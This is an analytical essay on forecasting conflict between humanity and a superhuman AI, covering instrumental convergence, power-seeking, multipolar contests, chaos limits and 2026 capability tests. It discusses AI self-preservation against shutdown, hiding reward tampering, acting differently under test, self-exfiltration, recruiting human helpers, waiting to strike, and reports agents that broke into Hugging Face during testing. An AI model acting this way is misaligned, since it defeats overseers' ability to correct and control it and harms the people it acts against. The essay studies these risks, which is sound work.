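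### Predicting the means without the end

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Bostrom (2012) argues that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. An AI could be brilliant and care only about counting the grains of sand on one beach. Bostrom suggests three ways to predict its behaviour. If its designers know how to set its goals, we can find out what they chose. If they build it by copying a human brain, it may inherit human motives. If neither applies, we can look for things that would be useful for almost any goal.

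*Instrumental convergence* is the idea that agents with very different goals have reason to pursue the same means. For example, an AI that counts sand and one that cures cancer could both do more with extra computers, and neither could do anything once switched off. In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that advanced AI systems would tend to protect themselves, guard their goals against modification and acquire resources. He called these tendencies drives because they would be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

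Instrumental convergence lets us predict some of an agent's moves without knowing its final goal, whereas in chess we know the final goal but can't predict the moves. Someone who sees a hundred lorries leave a depot can predict that most of them will stop for fuel, without knowing where any of them is going. If many different goals would lead an AI to take over the world's energy supply, people would lose that energy whichever goal it had, so the outcome would be equifinal. We still couldn't predict what the AI would do with the energy.

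An AI with a modest goal may not need much power. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow gives the example of an AI whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, where stopping to hoard resources would only delay the delivery.

### Counting goals

Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) tried to prove a form of instrumental convergence mathematically. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, explains and criticises their result. They imagine an agent that moves among a finite number of states and receives a reward in each. They define the power of a state s as

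Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)].

Here R(s) is the reward in state s, and V*(s) is the largest total reward the agent can collect starting from s. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by γ, so a patient agent has a γ close to 1. E is the average over all the rewards the states might have.

Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. After a shutdown the agent stays in one state forever, so the power of that state is 0.5, the average reward. A very patient agent that can move to any of nine other states and stay there will pick the best one, which gives it a power of about 0.9. Nine times out of ten it will prefer one of those nine states to shutdown, because each of the ten is equally likely to have the highest reward. Turner and colleagues prove a much more general version, in which agents tend to keep their options open. They conjecture that such agents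 would also accumulate resources at the expense of others.

Thorstad answers with a thought experiment called Dreamland, which replaces the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave and in which it can only count sheep. If there are 1,000 of these states and nine others, the same counting implies that about 99% of agents would choose to count sheep. Turner and colleagues could reply that an intelligent agent would see that the 1,000 states are practically the same. But then we also need a reason to treat shutdown as one state out of ten. As with Yudkowsky's measure of optimisation, the answer depends on how we divide up the possibilities.

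### An AI with random desires

Gallow asks what we could predict about an imaginary AI called Sia if its desires were a random sample of all possible desires. Given any two plans with different consequences, Sia is equally likely to prefer either, even if one is conquering the world and the other is gardening. When there are more than two plans, Sia is more likely to choose some than others. Gallow finds biases towards plans that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards choices that allow more choices later. He finds no bias towards survival, self-improvement or acquiring resources as such.

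Suppose Sia sees a different prize on each of five days, and the game ends when it takes one. It will pass up the first prize 80% of the time, because that prize is its favourite only one time in five. But leaving more choices open can be dangerous. Suppose Sia can play up to five rounds of Russian roulette and may stop before any of them. Only one of its six possible plans is to stop before the first round, so if Sia is equally likely to adopt any plan, there is a five in six chance that it will risk its life.

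Gallow also warns that even if Sia were somewhat more likely to exterminate humanity than to devote itself to dancing the Macarena, both could be very unlikely.

Real developers don't choose an AI's desires at random, and Gallow accepts that this is a fair concern. They train systems to complete increasingly long tasks. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues on this basis that his result misses the point. If a goal requires an AI to keep running for a year, shutting it down after six months sets the goal back, whatever a random agent would prefer. An AI with such a goal therefore has some reason to avoid shutdown, but we can't tell from this how far it would go to do so.

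### How much power an AI would seek

Thorstad says money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An AI might likewise find power useful without seeking enough of it to disempower humanity. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make the same point about nation-states, which seek power but don't destroy every competitor. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) similarly argues that even if survival is useful to an AI, it doesn't follow that the AI would resist shutdown in catastrophic ways.

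Bank customers and neighbouring states are safer because people share some values and can retaliate. A superhuman AI might not share those values and might have no reason to fear retaliation. Thorstad thinks language models already show some restraint. He asked GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and it refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up research. This is weak evidence, because what a model says in conversation may not match what it would do with real power. Bostrom would add that a system can understand morality without being motivated by it.

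In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) treats power as the range of results an agent can bring about. He finds that we can't always say which of two situations gives an agent more power. Suppose four outcomes are equally likely, and an AI can either eliminate one or raise the chance of one to a half. If three are good and one is terrible, it should eliminate the terrible one, which makes a good result certain. If only one is good, it should raise the chance of that one to a half, because eliminating another would raise it only to a third. A forecaster who doesn't know which outcomes the AI prefers therefore can't predict its choice.

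This difficulty largely disappears for an AI that could bring about almost any outcome with near certainty, since that much power would help with almost every goal. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is a better guide when near-absolute power is within reach. We can learn relatively little from it about an AI surrounded by strong rivals, for which seeking power would be risky and take a lot of resources. How well we can infer what an AI with unknown aims will do therefore depends on how many sides there are.

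### If the aims are compatible

If a superhuman AI had aims compatible with ours, its skill would make good outcomes easier to predict, just as the friend's driving skill reassures his passenger. If there were a 30% chance that its aims conflicted with ours, and a 99% chance that it would win if they did, the overall chance of humanity losing to it would be about 30%. Making the AI stronger could barely raise this figure, but halving the chance of conflicting aims would halve it.

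Good intentions might not be enough, however. Conitzer argues in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* that a superintelligent AI would be hard to instruct sensibly, even if it wanted to follow the instructions.

### More than two sides

A weaker chess player has no third party to help him. In a contest with three sides, the weakest can have the best chance of winning. Suppose three people take turns shooting, in an order drawn by lot, until only one is left. Ann always hits, Ben hits 80% of the time and Carl 50%. Ann and Ben aim at each other, since each is the other's greatest threat. Carl does best by firing into the air until one of them is dead, because he then gets the first shot at the survivor. Carl wins 52% of the time, Ann 30% and Ben 18%.

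If Ann and Ben agree to shoot Carl before they turn on each other, his chance falls to about 2%. Similarly, humanity's position against two superhuman AIs with different aims might be strong or hopeless, depending on whether the AIs could cooperate. Bostrom suggests that AIs could enforce deals with one another if they were able to change their own goals and let others verify the change. Humans can't prove their intentions that way, so they might be left out of such deals.

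Humans would also have AI systems of their own, so the relevant gap would be between the hostile AI and everything people could use against it. The human side's systems would help little if they shared the hostile AI's flaw, for example because developers had trained them in the same way.

Some people could also side with an AI, which could pay them, persuade them or hide what it was. Hernán Cortés took the Aztec capital in 1521 with about a thousand Spaniards and tens of thousands of local allies, many of whom had their own reasons to fight the Aztecs. So anyone making a forecast about "humanity" has to specify which people would be on which side.

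### Capability and power

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that a very capable AI need not be powerful, where power means the ability to change one's environment. Modern humans have much the same brains as their prehistoric ancestors but far more power, because they have better tools and knowledge. AI could add to human power in the same way.

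Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities may keep increasing indefinitely, but they would rather focus on keeping capable systems from gaining dangerous power. Many people who worry about superintelligence assume that a sufficiently capable AI will gain power, so they concentrate on giving it harmless goals. Narayanan and Kapoor propose strict limits on what each system can access, monitoring, automatic cut-offs and human control of important decisions. They also think companies have a commercial reason to keep control, because an unreliable system is a poor product. They expect AI to spread through the economy slowly enough for people to adapt.

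Scott Alexander and the AI Futures Project (2025), a group that publishes scenarios of rapid AI progress, argue in their reply, *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, that people adopt AI much faster and with much less caution than Narayanan and Kapoor suppose. In a later joint article, the two camps agreed that AI should not control critical systems for now, and that truly general AI would not be a normal technology if someone built and deployed it soon.

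Much of the remaining dispute is about whether capability can produce power. An AI that is good at hacking, earning money or persuading people has ways to get around limits on its access. Companies may also relax those limits because a system with more access can do more work. If 100 companies each have a 1% chance a year of losing control of such a system, and the failures are independent, the chance that at least one loses control within a year is 63%. But one escape would not defeat humanity if the other 99 systems remained available to contain it.

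### Early leads among developers

Whether humanity faces one AI or many depends partly on how far ahead the leading developer is. If every developer's AI becomes twice as capable each year, a developer with a six-month lead always has a system about 1.4 times as capable as its nearest rival's. The ratio would grow if AI systems did much of the research needed to improve themselves.

Suppose that doubling an AI's capability makes it improve four times as fast. This is increasing returns of the same strength as in the urn with p = 2, and in the model capability becomes infinite on a particular date. If a rival follows the same curve six months behind, then m months before that date the leader's advantage is

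(m + 6)/m.

Five years before the date when projected capability becomes infinite, a six-month lead makes the leading system 1.1 times as capable as its rival. One month before that date, the same lead makes it seven times as capable. Real capability cannot become infinite, and a shortage of chips or electricity could end this growth early. Rivals can also narrow the lead by hiring away staff, copying published methods or stealing the system itself.

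Strong feedback would therefore tend to produce one dominant AI that could gain near-absolute power. Tarsney finds instrumental convergence most informative when such power is within reach. Weaker feedback or easy copying would tend to produce several rivals. If one AI came to dominate, small early events could determine whose it was, and therefore its goals and safeguards. Developers who expect lock-in also have a reason to rush, because they fear second place will be worth little.

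### Open rules

Both sides would have to obey the laws of physics. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, a forum post, points out that any AI would have to get energy and move it to where it was needed. But there is no complete list of the legal, economic and military moves each side could make. An AI could set up companies, bribe officials or design new weapons, while governments could cut off its electricity or seize the buildings that house it.

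This freedom may favour whichever side is better at finding moves. A commenter on the post compares games that allow increasingly complex strategies. A perfect program can't beat a careful human at tic-tac-toe, but programs easily beat us at chess, and Go offers even more room for strategy. If the trend continues, a superhuman AI's advantage should be even larger in the real world.

On the other hand, programs got that good by playing millions of games under fixed rules. Understanding AI's *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence* gives the example of an AI planning a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Nobody can stage practice invasions, and the AI could not work out the morale of Taiwan's soldiers from first principles. The program that beat KataGo had unlimited practice against its opponent, which an AI would not have against humanity. Developers can get more practice against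 an AI, because they can run copies of it thousands of times and reset them. But their tests would mislead them if the AI recognised a test and behaved differently.

Open rules could help the AI and still make its victory harder to predict. Suppose we would give it a 95% chance of winning under fixed rules. Suppose we also think there is an 80% chance that open rules raise this to 99.5%, and a 20% chance that people find an unexpected countermeasure that lowers it to 50%. Our forecast under open rules should then fall to about 90%.

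### The starting position

Humans would start a conflict with a superhuman AI in control of the power stations, the factories and the weapons, whereas chess players start with equal armies. The forum post estimates, from ratings rather than an actual match, that AlphaZero, a chess program far stronger than any human, would play at about the level of a club player without its queen, so a grandmaster should beat it reliably. The estimate may be too low for programs trained to play with a handicap. A version of Leela Chess Zero trained to start without a knight has beaten grandmasters in fast games.

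People also decide how much to handicap the AI. An AI without access to bank accounts, laboratories or its own code starts much further behind than one that already runs a company. The handicap shrinks whenever somebody finds it profitable to hand the AI another task, so to forecast the starting position we would have to forecast what many competing organisations will do.

People could also avoid the contest by not building the system, but no single person or organisation makes this choice for humanity. If ten organisations can build a superhuman AI and nine refuse, the tenth can still build it.

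### What would count as losing

Checkmate has an exact definition, but people who predict humanity's defeat mean several different things. *Extinction* is the clearest, and it is an absorbing state, so no later success could reverse it. *Loss of control* means that people can no longer correct or remove the AI systems that run the world, whether or not anyone survives. If an AI killed everyone, human control would end too, so loss of control must be at least as likely as extinction by AI. If we put loss of control at 20% and think half of those cases would end in extinction, our forecast for extinction by AI should be 10%.

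An AI could take control and leave people alive because it had some use for them, cared about them slightly or had no reason to kill them. We therefore need to know more about the AI's aims to predict extinction than to predict loss of control. Instrumental convergence supports a forecast of extinction only if pursuing power would lead the AI to kill people or take what they need to live.

*Gradual dependence*, described in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025), does not require a hostile AI. Companies and governments hand over work and decisions to AI because it does them better or more cheaply, and those that refuse fall behind. Governments that no longer rely on their citizens' labour or taxes then have less reason to listen to them. A forecast of this outcome is based on competition, as a forecast of prices is, rather than on a skill gap between two opponents.

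Gradual dependence has no decisive event like the capture of a king, and people can depend heavily on a technology, as they do on electricity, without losing control of it. A forecaster would have to specify in advance which abilities people must still have in a given year to count as being in control, such as being able to switch off the AI systems that run food distribution without causing a famine.

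## Humanity against a superhuman AI: the skill gap and the room for luck

No chess-style rating exists for an AI's ability to take control of the world, or for humanity's ability to stop it. People have to estimate the gap between the two indirectly, from the speed of computers, the limits of prediction and tests of existing AI systems.

Computers already have large advantages. *The Problem*, an essay on the dangers of AI, points out that transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire. It also cites the Go program AlphaGo Zero, which took three days to go from knowing nothing about the game to playing far better than any human. But even a very fast-thinking AI has to wait as long as anyone else for a crop to grow or an election to take place.

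### Planning far ahead

Barak and Edelman (2022), in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, accept that AI may become far better than people in many fields, including hacking and parts of science. They doubt that it would have a large advantage in long-range strategy. A supercomputer forecasts tomorrow's weather much better than a rule of thumb, but for a particular day next month, neither does much better than the seasonal average. Barak and Edelman think companies and countries are similarly hard to predict far ahead, because so many people are reacting to one another.

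A chess program may sacrifice its queen because it has worked out an answer to every reply. In a chaotic world, such an elaborate plan would depend on too many guesses. If each guess has a 90% chance of being right, a plan that needs 20 independent guesses to be right will work 12% of the time, and one that needs two will work 81% of the time. In replies to readers on LessWrong, *AI will change the world but won't take it over* argues that complex rules are more sensitive to noise, so simple ones account for most of the results in the long run.

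Barak and Edelman also argue that a hostile AI should be compared with humans who have AI of their own. They distinguish *short-term AI*, which produces work that people can judge on its merits, such as software or bridge designs, from *long-term AI*, which pursues its own strategy over years. They imagine a firm with a human chief executive and AI engineers competing against one run entirely by AI. If extra intelligence adds little to long-range strategy, the human-led firm should be able to keep up. People could also use short-term AI to write provably secure software, leaving a hostile AI fewer ways to break in.

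They also expect long-range skill to be harder to train. Suppose an AI receives a reward only after 1,000 steps, and each step has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end. About one attempt in 23,000 will reach the reward, so the AI has very few successes to learn from.

Chess offers mixed support for the idea that humans with AI could keep up. Barak and Edelman mention that teams of a human and a chess engine consistently beat engines alone in the 1990s and 2000s. No major tournament for such teams seems to have been held since AlphaZero, presumably because the human no longer added anything. Barak and Edelman in effect expect people to remain useful for much longer in strategy than they did in chess.

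The human side must also be able to trust its AI. If developers reward a coding system for good test results and few complaints, they also reward it for hiding faults. If they punish only the tampering they discover, the system may learn to hide its tampering for longer, and it could end up with long-term goals even though they meant it to have only short-term ones.

### Swedish doctors and chief executives

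Barak and Edelman support their argument with results from the Swedish army's enlistment tests, which nearly all men took at about 18. The figures come from *Who Becomes a Politician?* by Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2017). Cognitive scores run from 1 to 9, and the middle 20% of men score 5.

| Occupation | Average cognitive score | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Mayors | 6.2 | 679 |
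| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 802 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 675 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 1,926 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 640 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 568 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 530 |
| Political scientists | 6.8 | 513 |

Barak and Edelman think politicians and chief executives make longer-range decisions than doctors or lawyers do. Yet these leaders have lower cognitive scores. If processing information quickly were the key to leadership, leaders should come from the top 0.1% of scorers. Large companies pay their chief executives so much that they would presumably hire cleverer ones if it helped.

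AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) suggests another reading of the data, that chief executives may also need qualities such as charisma, which companies have to trade off against intelligence. The army's psychologists also interviewed men with a cognitive score of at least 5 and rated their potential as leaders. Dal Bó and colleagues found that politicians and chief executives did better on this rating than the academics. An AI might not have to trade off intelligence against leadership ability.

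Intelligence also seems to matter among leaders, since average scores rise with the size of the company. *Are CEOs born leaders?*, by Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, studied about 26,000 Swedish chief executives using the same army tests. The median head of a large company was in the top 17% of men for cognitive ability, and in the top 5% for a combination of cognitive ability, personality and height. But over 100 times as many male managers had a better combination than that and did not become head of a large company during the seven years of the study. Luck, or skills that the army didn't measure, must therefore matter a lot.

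Barak and Edelman's division of jobs is also debatable. A reader pointed out that mathematicians may work on a programme for decades, while many companies focus on the next quarter. A more basic problem is that all these scores come from humans. They suggest that a very clever person is not much better at running a company than a fairly clever one, but we can't infer from this how well an AI far outside the human range would run one.

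### Skills with a low ceiling

In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue that chaos limits what even an AI with unlimited computing power can predict. Beyond about ten days, weather simulations are less accurate than historical averages. More computing power can't remove the initial uncertainty, which grows exponentially.

AI Impacts compares three games to show where an AI could outperform people. Humans already play tic-tac-toe almost perfectly, so an AI can't do much better, but it can do far better at chess. In pinball, chaos keeps better planning from helping much, although faster reactions would still help.

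Heninger and Johnson think some human behaviour may be unpredictable in the same way, because single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically. This would make people harder to manipulate. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how strongly chaos in the brain affects what a person does, and that a superintelligence could be better than us at predicting the statistics of a chaotic system, such as how often something happens.

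AI Impacts nevertheless doubts that humans with AI assistance could compete with a superintelligence. Humans are bad at many things that are not inherently unpredictable, and intelligence gives some advantage even in chaotic systems. Barak and Edelman's argument suggests that the skill gap is smaller than one might expect, but does not show that it is close to zero.

### Small handicaps

In *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*, Hoel argues that luck and small asymmetries can matter more than intelligence. If a superhuman chess player has only its king and pawns, an ordinary player can beat it by trading off pieces. In StarCraft, a computer game about gathering resources and building armies, he thinks the best humans would probably win consistently if the superintelligence started 30 seconds late. He compares conquering the world to starting with one unit when the opponent's bases already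 cover the map.

Hoel's estimate for StarCraft is a guess, but he is right that a large enough handicap can outweigh any amount of skill. How much this protects humanity depends on whether the handicap lasts. It would shrink as people handed decisions over to AI, and an AI could run as many copies of itself as it had computers for. Hoel says a superintelligence would know it could not win, but then it would have a reason to wait until its position improved.

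### Ways around chaos

An AI could choose plans that don't depend on unpredictable things. Hoel asks how a superintelligence could conquer the world if it can't predict next week's weather, and a reader replied that it doesn't need the forecast if its plan works in any weather. A farmer who can't forecast rain can still install irrigation. A reader of Barak and Edelman's essay argued that an AI needs to find only one strategy with a large advantage, so critics have to explain why none exists. The AI would still have to recognise that strategy without being able to rehearse it in the real world.

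A hostile AI could also correct its plan as it went along, like the controller that kept a pinball on course with frequent small nudges. AI Impacts notes that people can partly control the weather by seeding clouds, although they can't predict it far ahead. Such control needs continual adjustments, and the AI might not be able to make them often enough if it had to hide or lost contact with part of its operation.

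A third reply is that the AI only needs to do better than its opponents. If people can foresee the effects of a policy for five months and an AI can foresee them for six, chaos limits both, but the AI still has an advantage. If the argument from chaos implied that nobody can plan, it would be wrong, because people have built cities and travelled to the moon in a world full of chaotic systems. Critics would have to show that little useful order is left for a cleverer planner to find.

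Defenders can use some of the same methods, including correcting their own plans and making themselves unpredictable on purpose. A guard who sets the time of each patrol by rolling dice gives an intruder no pattern to learn, however intelligent the intruder is. In rock-paper-scissors, nobody can do better than break even on average against a player who chooses at random. But unpredictability offers little protection if the AI has an option that works whatever the defender does.

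### Tests of AI systems in 2026

METR measures an AI model's *time horizon*, which is the length of software task it can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. In May 2026, METR estimated that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's tasks could reliably measure. At an 80% success rate, the model could complete tasks of only 3.1 hours, less than a fifth as long.

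The 80% figure matters because in a long plan, many steps must all succeed. If a plan has 30 independent steps, each with an 80% chance of success, it works only about once in 800 attempts. But if the AI notices each failure and can retry the step up to twice, the plan works 79% of the time. A long plan therefore depends heavily on whether the AI can detect its mistakes and whether a failed step alerts anyone.

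Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the time horizon in METR's original plot doubled every four months. At that rate, a horizon of 16 hours would grow to 2,000 hours, or one working year, in a little over two years.

Fithian (2026) and ErnestScribbler (2026) disagree with details of METR's statistical method. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. He found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but that a systematic error in the human task times could make the horizons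 too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026. According to Newsroom America, AI systems continued to improve quickly at tasks whose answers a computer can check, but remained weaker at judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI, its staff considered none of them useful. The systems also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

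AI systems do less well at real work than on benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google and finds that AI systems there succeed only at much shorter tasks than the leading forecasts imply. The length of the tasks that AI systems at OpenAI could complete 80% of the time also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than those forecasts predicted.

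These results fit Barak and Edelman's expectation that AI would be strongest at short tasks with a clear test of success. They also show that what counts as short is changing. None of the tests comes close to the years of strategy that Barak and Edelman had in mind, so we can't judge from them whether an AI chief executive would beat a human one with AI advisers.

Hacking is one of the skills a hostile AI would need. In a simulated network attack run by the UK government's AI Security Institute, AI completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 runs and later in 6 of 10. These samples are too small to measure reliably how fast AI is improving. If the true chance had been 45% both times, a difference at least this large would occur about a quarter of the time. It is more informative that AI completed the attack at all, although real defenders might notice the intruder and respond.

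Barak and Edelman were sceptical that intelligence would help much with persuasion, because even an adult struggles to talk a child out of a toy. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This is strong evidence that persuasive ability can exceed that of the best humans, although persuading someone to donate is much easier than persuading an engineer to release a dangerous system.

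An AI that can ask many people for help doesn't need to predict any one person's response. If each person independently has a 3% chance of agreeing, approaching 100 people gives a 95% chance of finding at least one helper. But people who refuse might report the request, so approaching more people could also raise the AI's chance of being caught.

The gap may also widen faster if AI speeds up AI research. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (The Indian Express, 2026) describes METR's 11-week investigation of Anthropic. METR found that scores on a combined index of AI tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and it attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Human researchers were still in control and mainly used AI as an assistant, much as in Barak and Edelman's picture, but METR saw signs that fully autonomous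 work would soon matter more.

### One decisive event or thousands

Chaos could reduce an AI's advantage in each decisive event and still leave the overall result predictable. If the AI has a 52% chance of winning each event, independently of the others, it wins a majority of 11 events 55% of the time, a majority of 1,001 events 90% of the time and a majority of 10,001 events almost always. A long struggle over markets, computer security and public opinion might contain thousands of such events, so humanity would not be safe just because the AI's advantage in each one was small.

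A conflict might instead depend on one early event. Suppose an AI tries to copy itself out of its developer's data centre, and the developer will delete it if the attempt fails. If the attempt has a 60% chance of success and the AI would win 99% of the conflicts that followed, its overall chance of winning is about 59%. Becoming stronger later can't raise this above 60%. The weaker side therefore has a reason to force a decisive test early, while the AI is still confined.

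An AI might also prefer a single decisive event if it could choose the moment. It could prepare until it thought the odds were good, and a surprise attack would leave defenders little time to correct their mistakes. A contest with few events therefore favours humanity only if people have some control over when those events happen.

Adding more decisive events doesn't remove our doubt about the size of the skill gap. Suppose we think there is a two in three chance that the AI has a clear edge, and a one in three chance that Barak and Edelman are right and humans with AI match it. In a very long contest, the AI would almost certainly win in the first case and would win half the time in the second. We should then give the AI about an 83% chance of winning, however many more decisive events there are.

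### Failed attempts as warnings

An AI's failed attempt to take control could teach people enough to prevent the next one. Suppose the first attempt has a 10% chance of success, and after each failure people halve the next attempt's chance. The chance that any attempt ever succeeds is then about 19%. But if new systems improve faster than defences, so that the chance doubles with each attempt, the chance that at least one of four attempts succeeds is 91%.

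A reckless AI would be more likely to give such a warning than a patient one, which would wait until it expected to win. A long period without any attempt is therefore weak evidence of safety, because we would expect the same from a harmless AI and from a dangerous one that was waiting.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR reported that about 700 agents took part, apparently to find out how the test was scored rather than to gain power. After this and other hacking incidents, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary global slowdown. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump disagreed.

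Even when people agree on what went wrong, they may fix only the method the AI used. KataGo's developers, for example, trained it to resist the cyclic attack, but new versions of the attack still worked.
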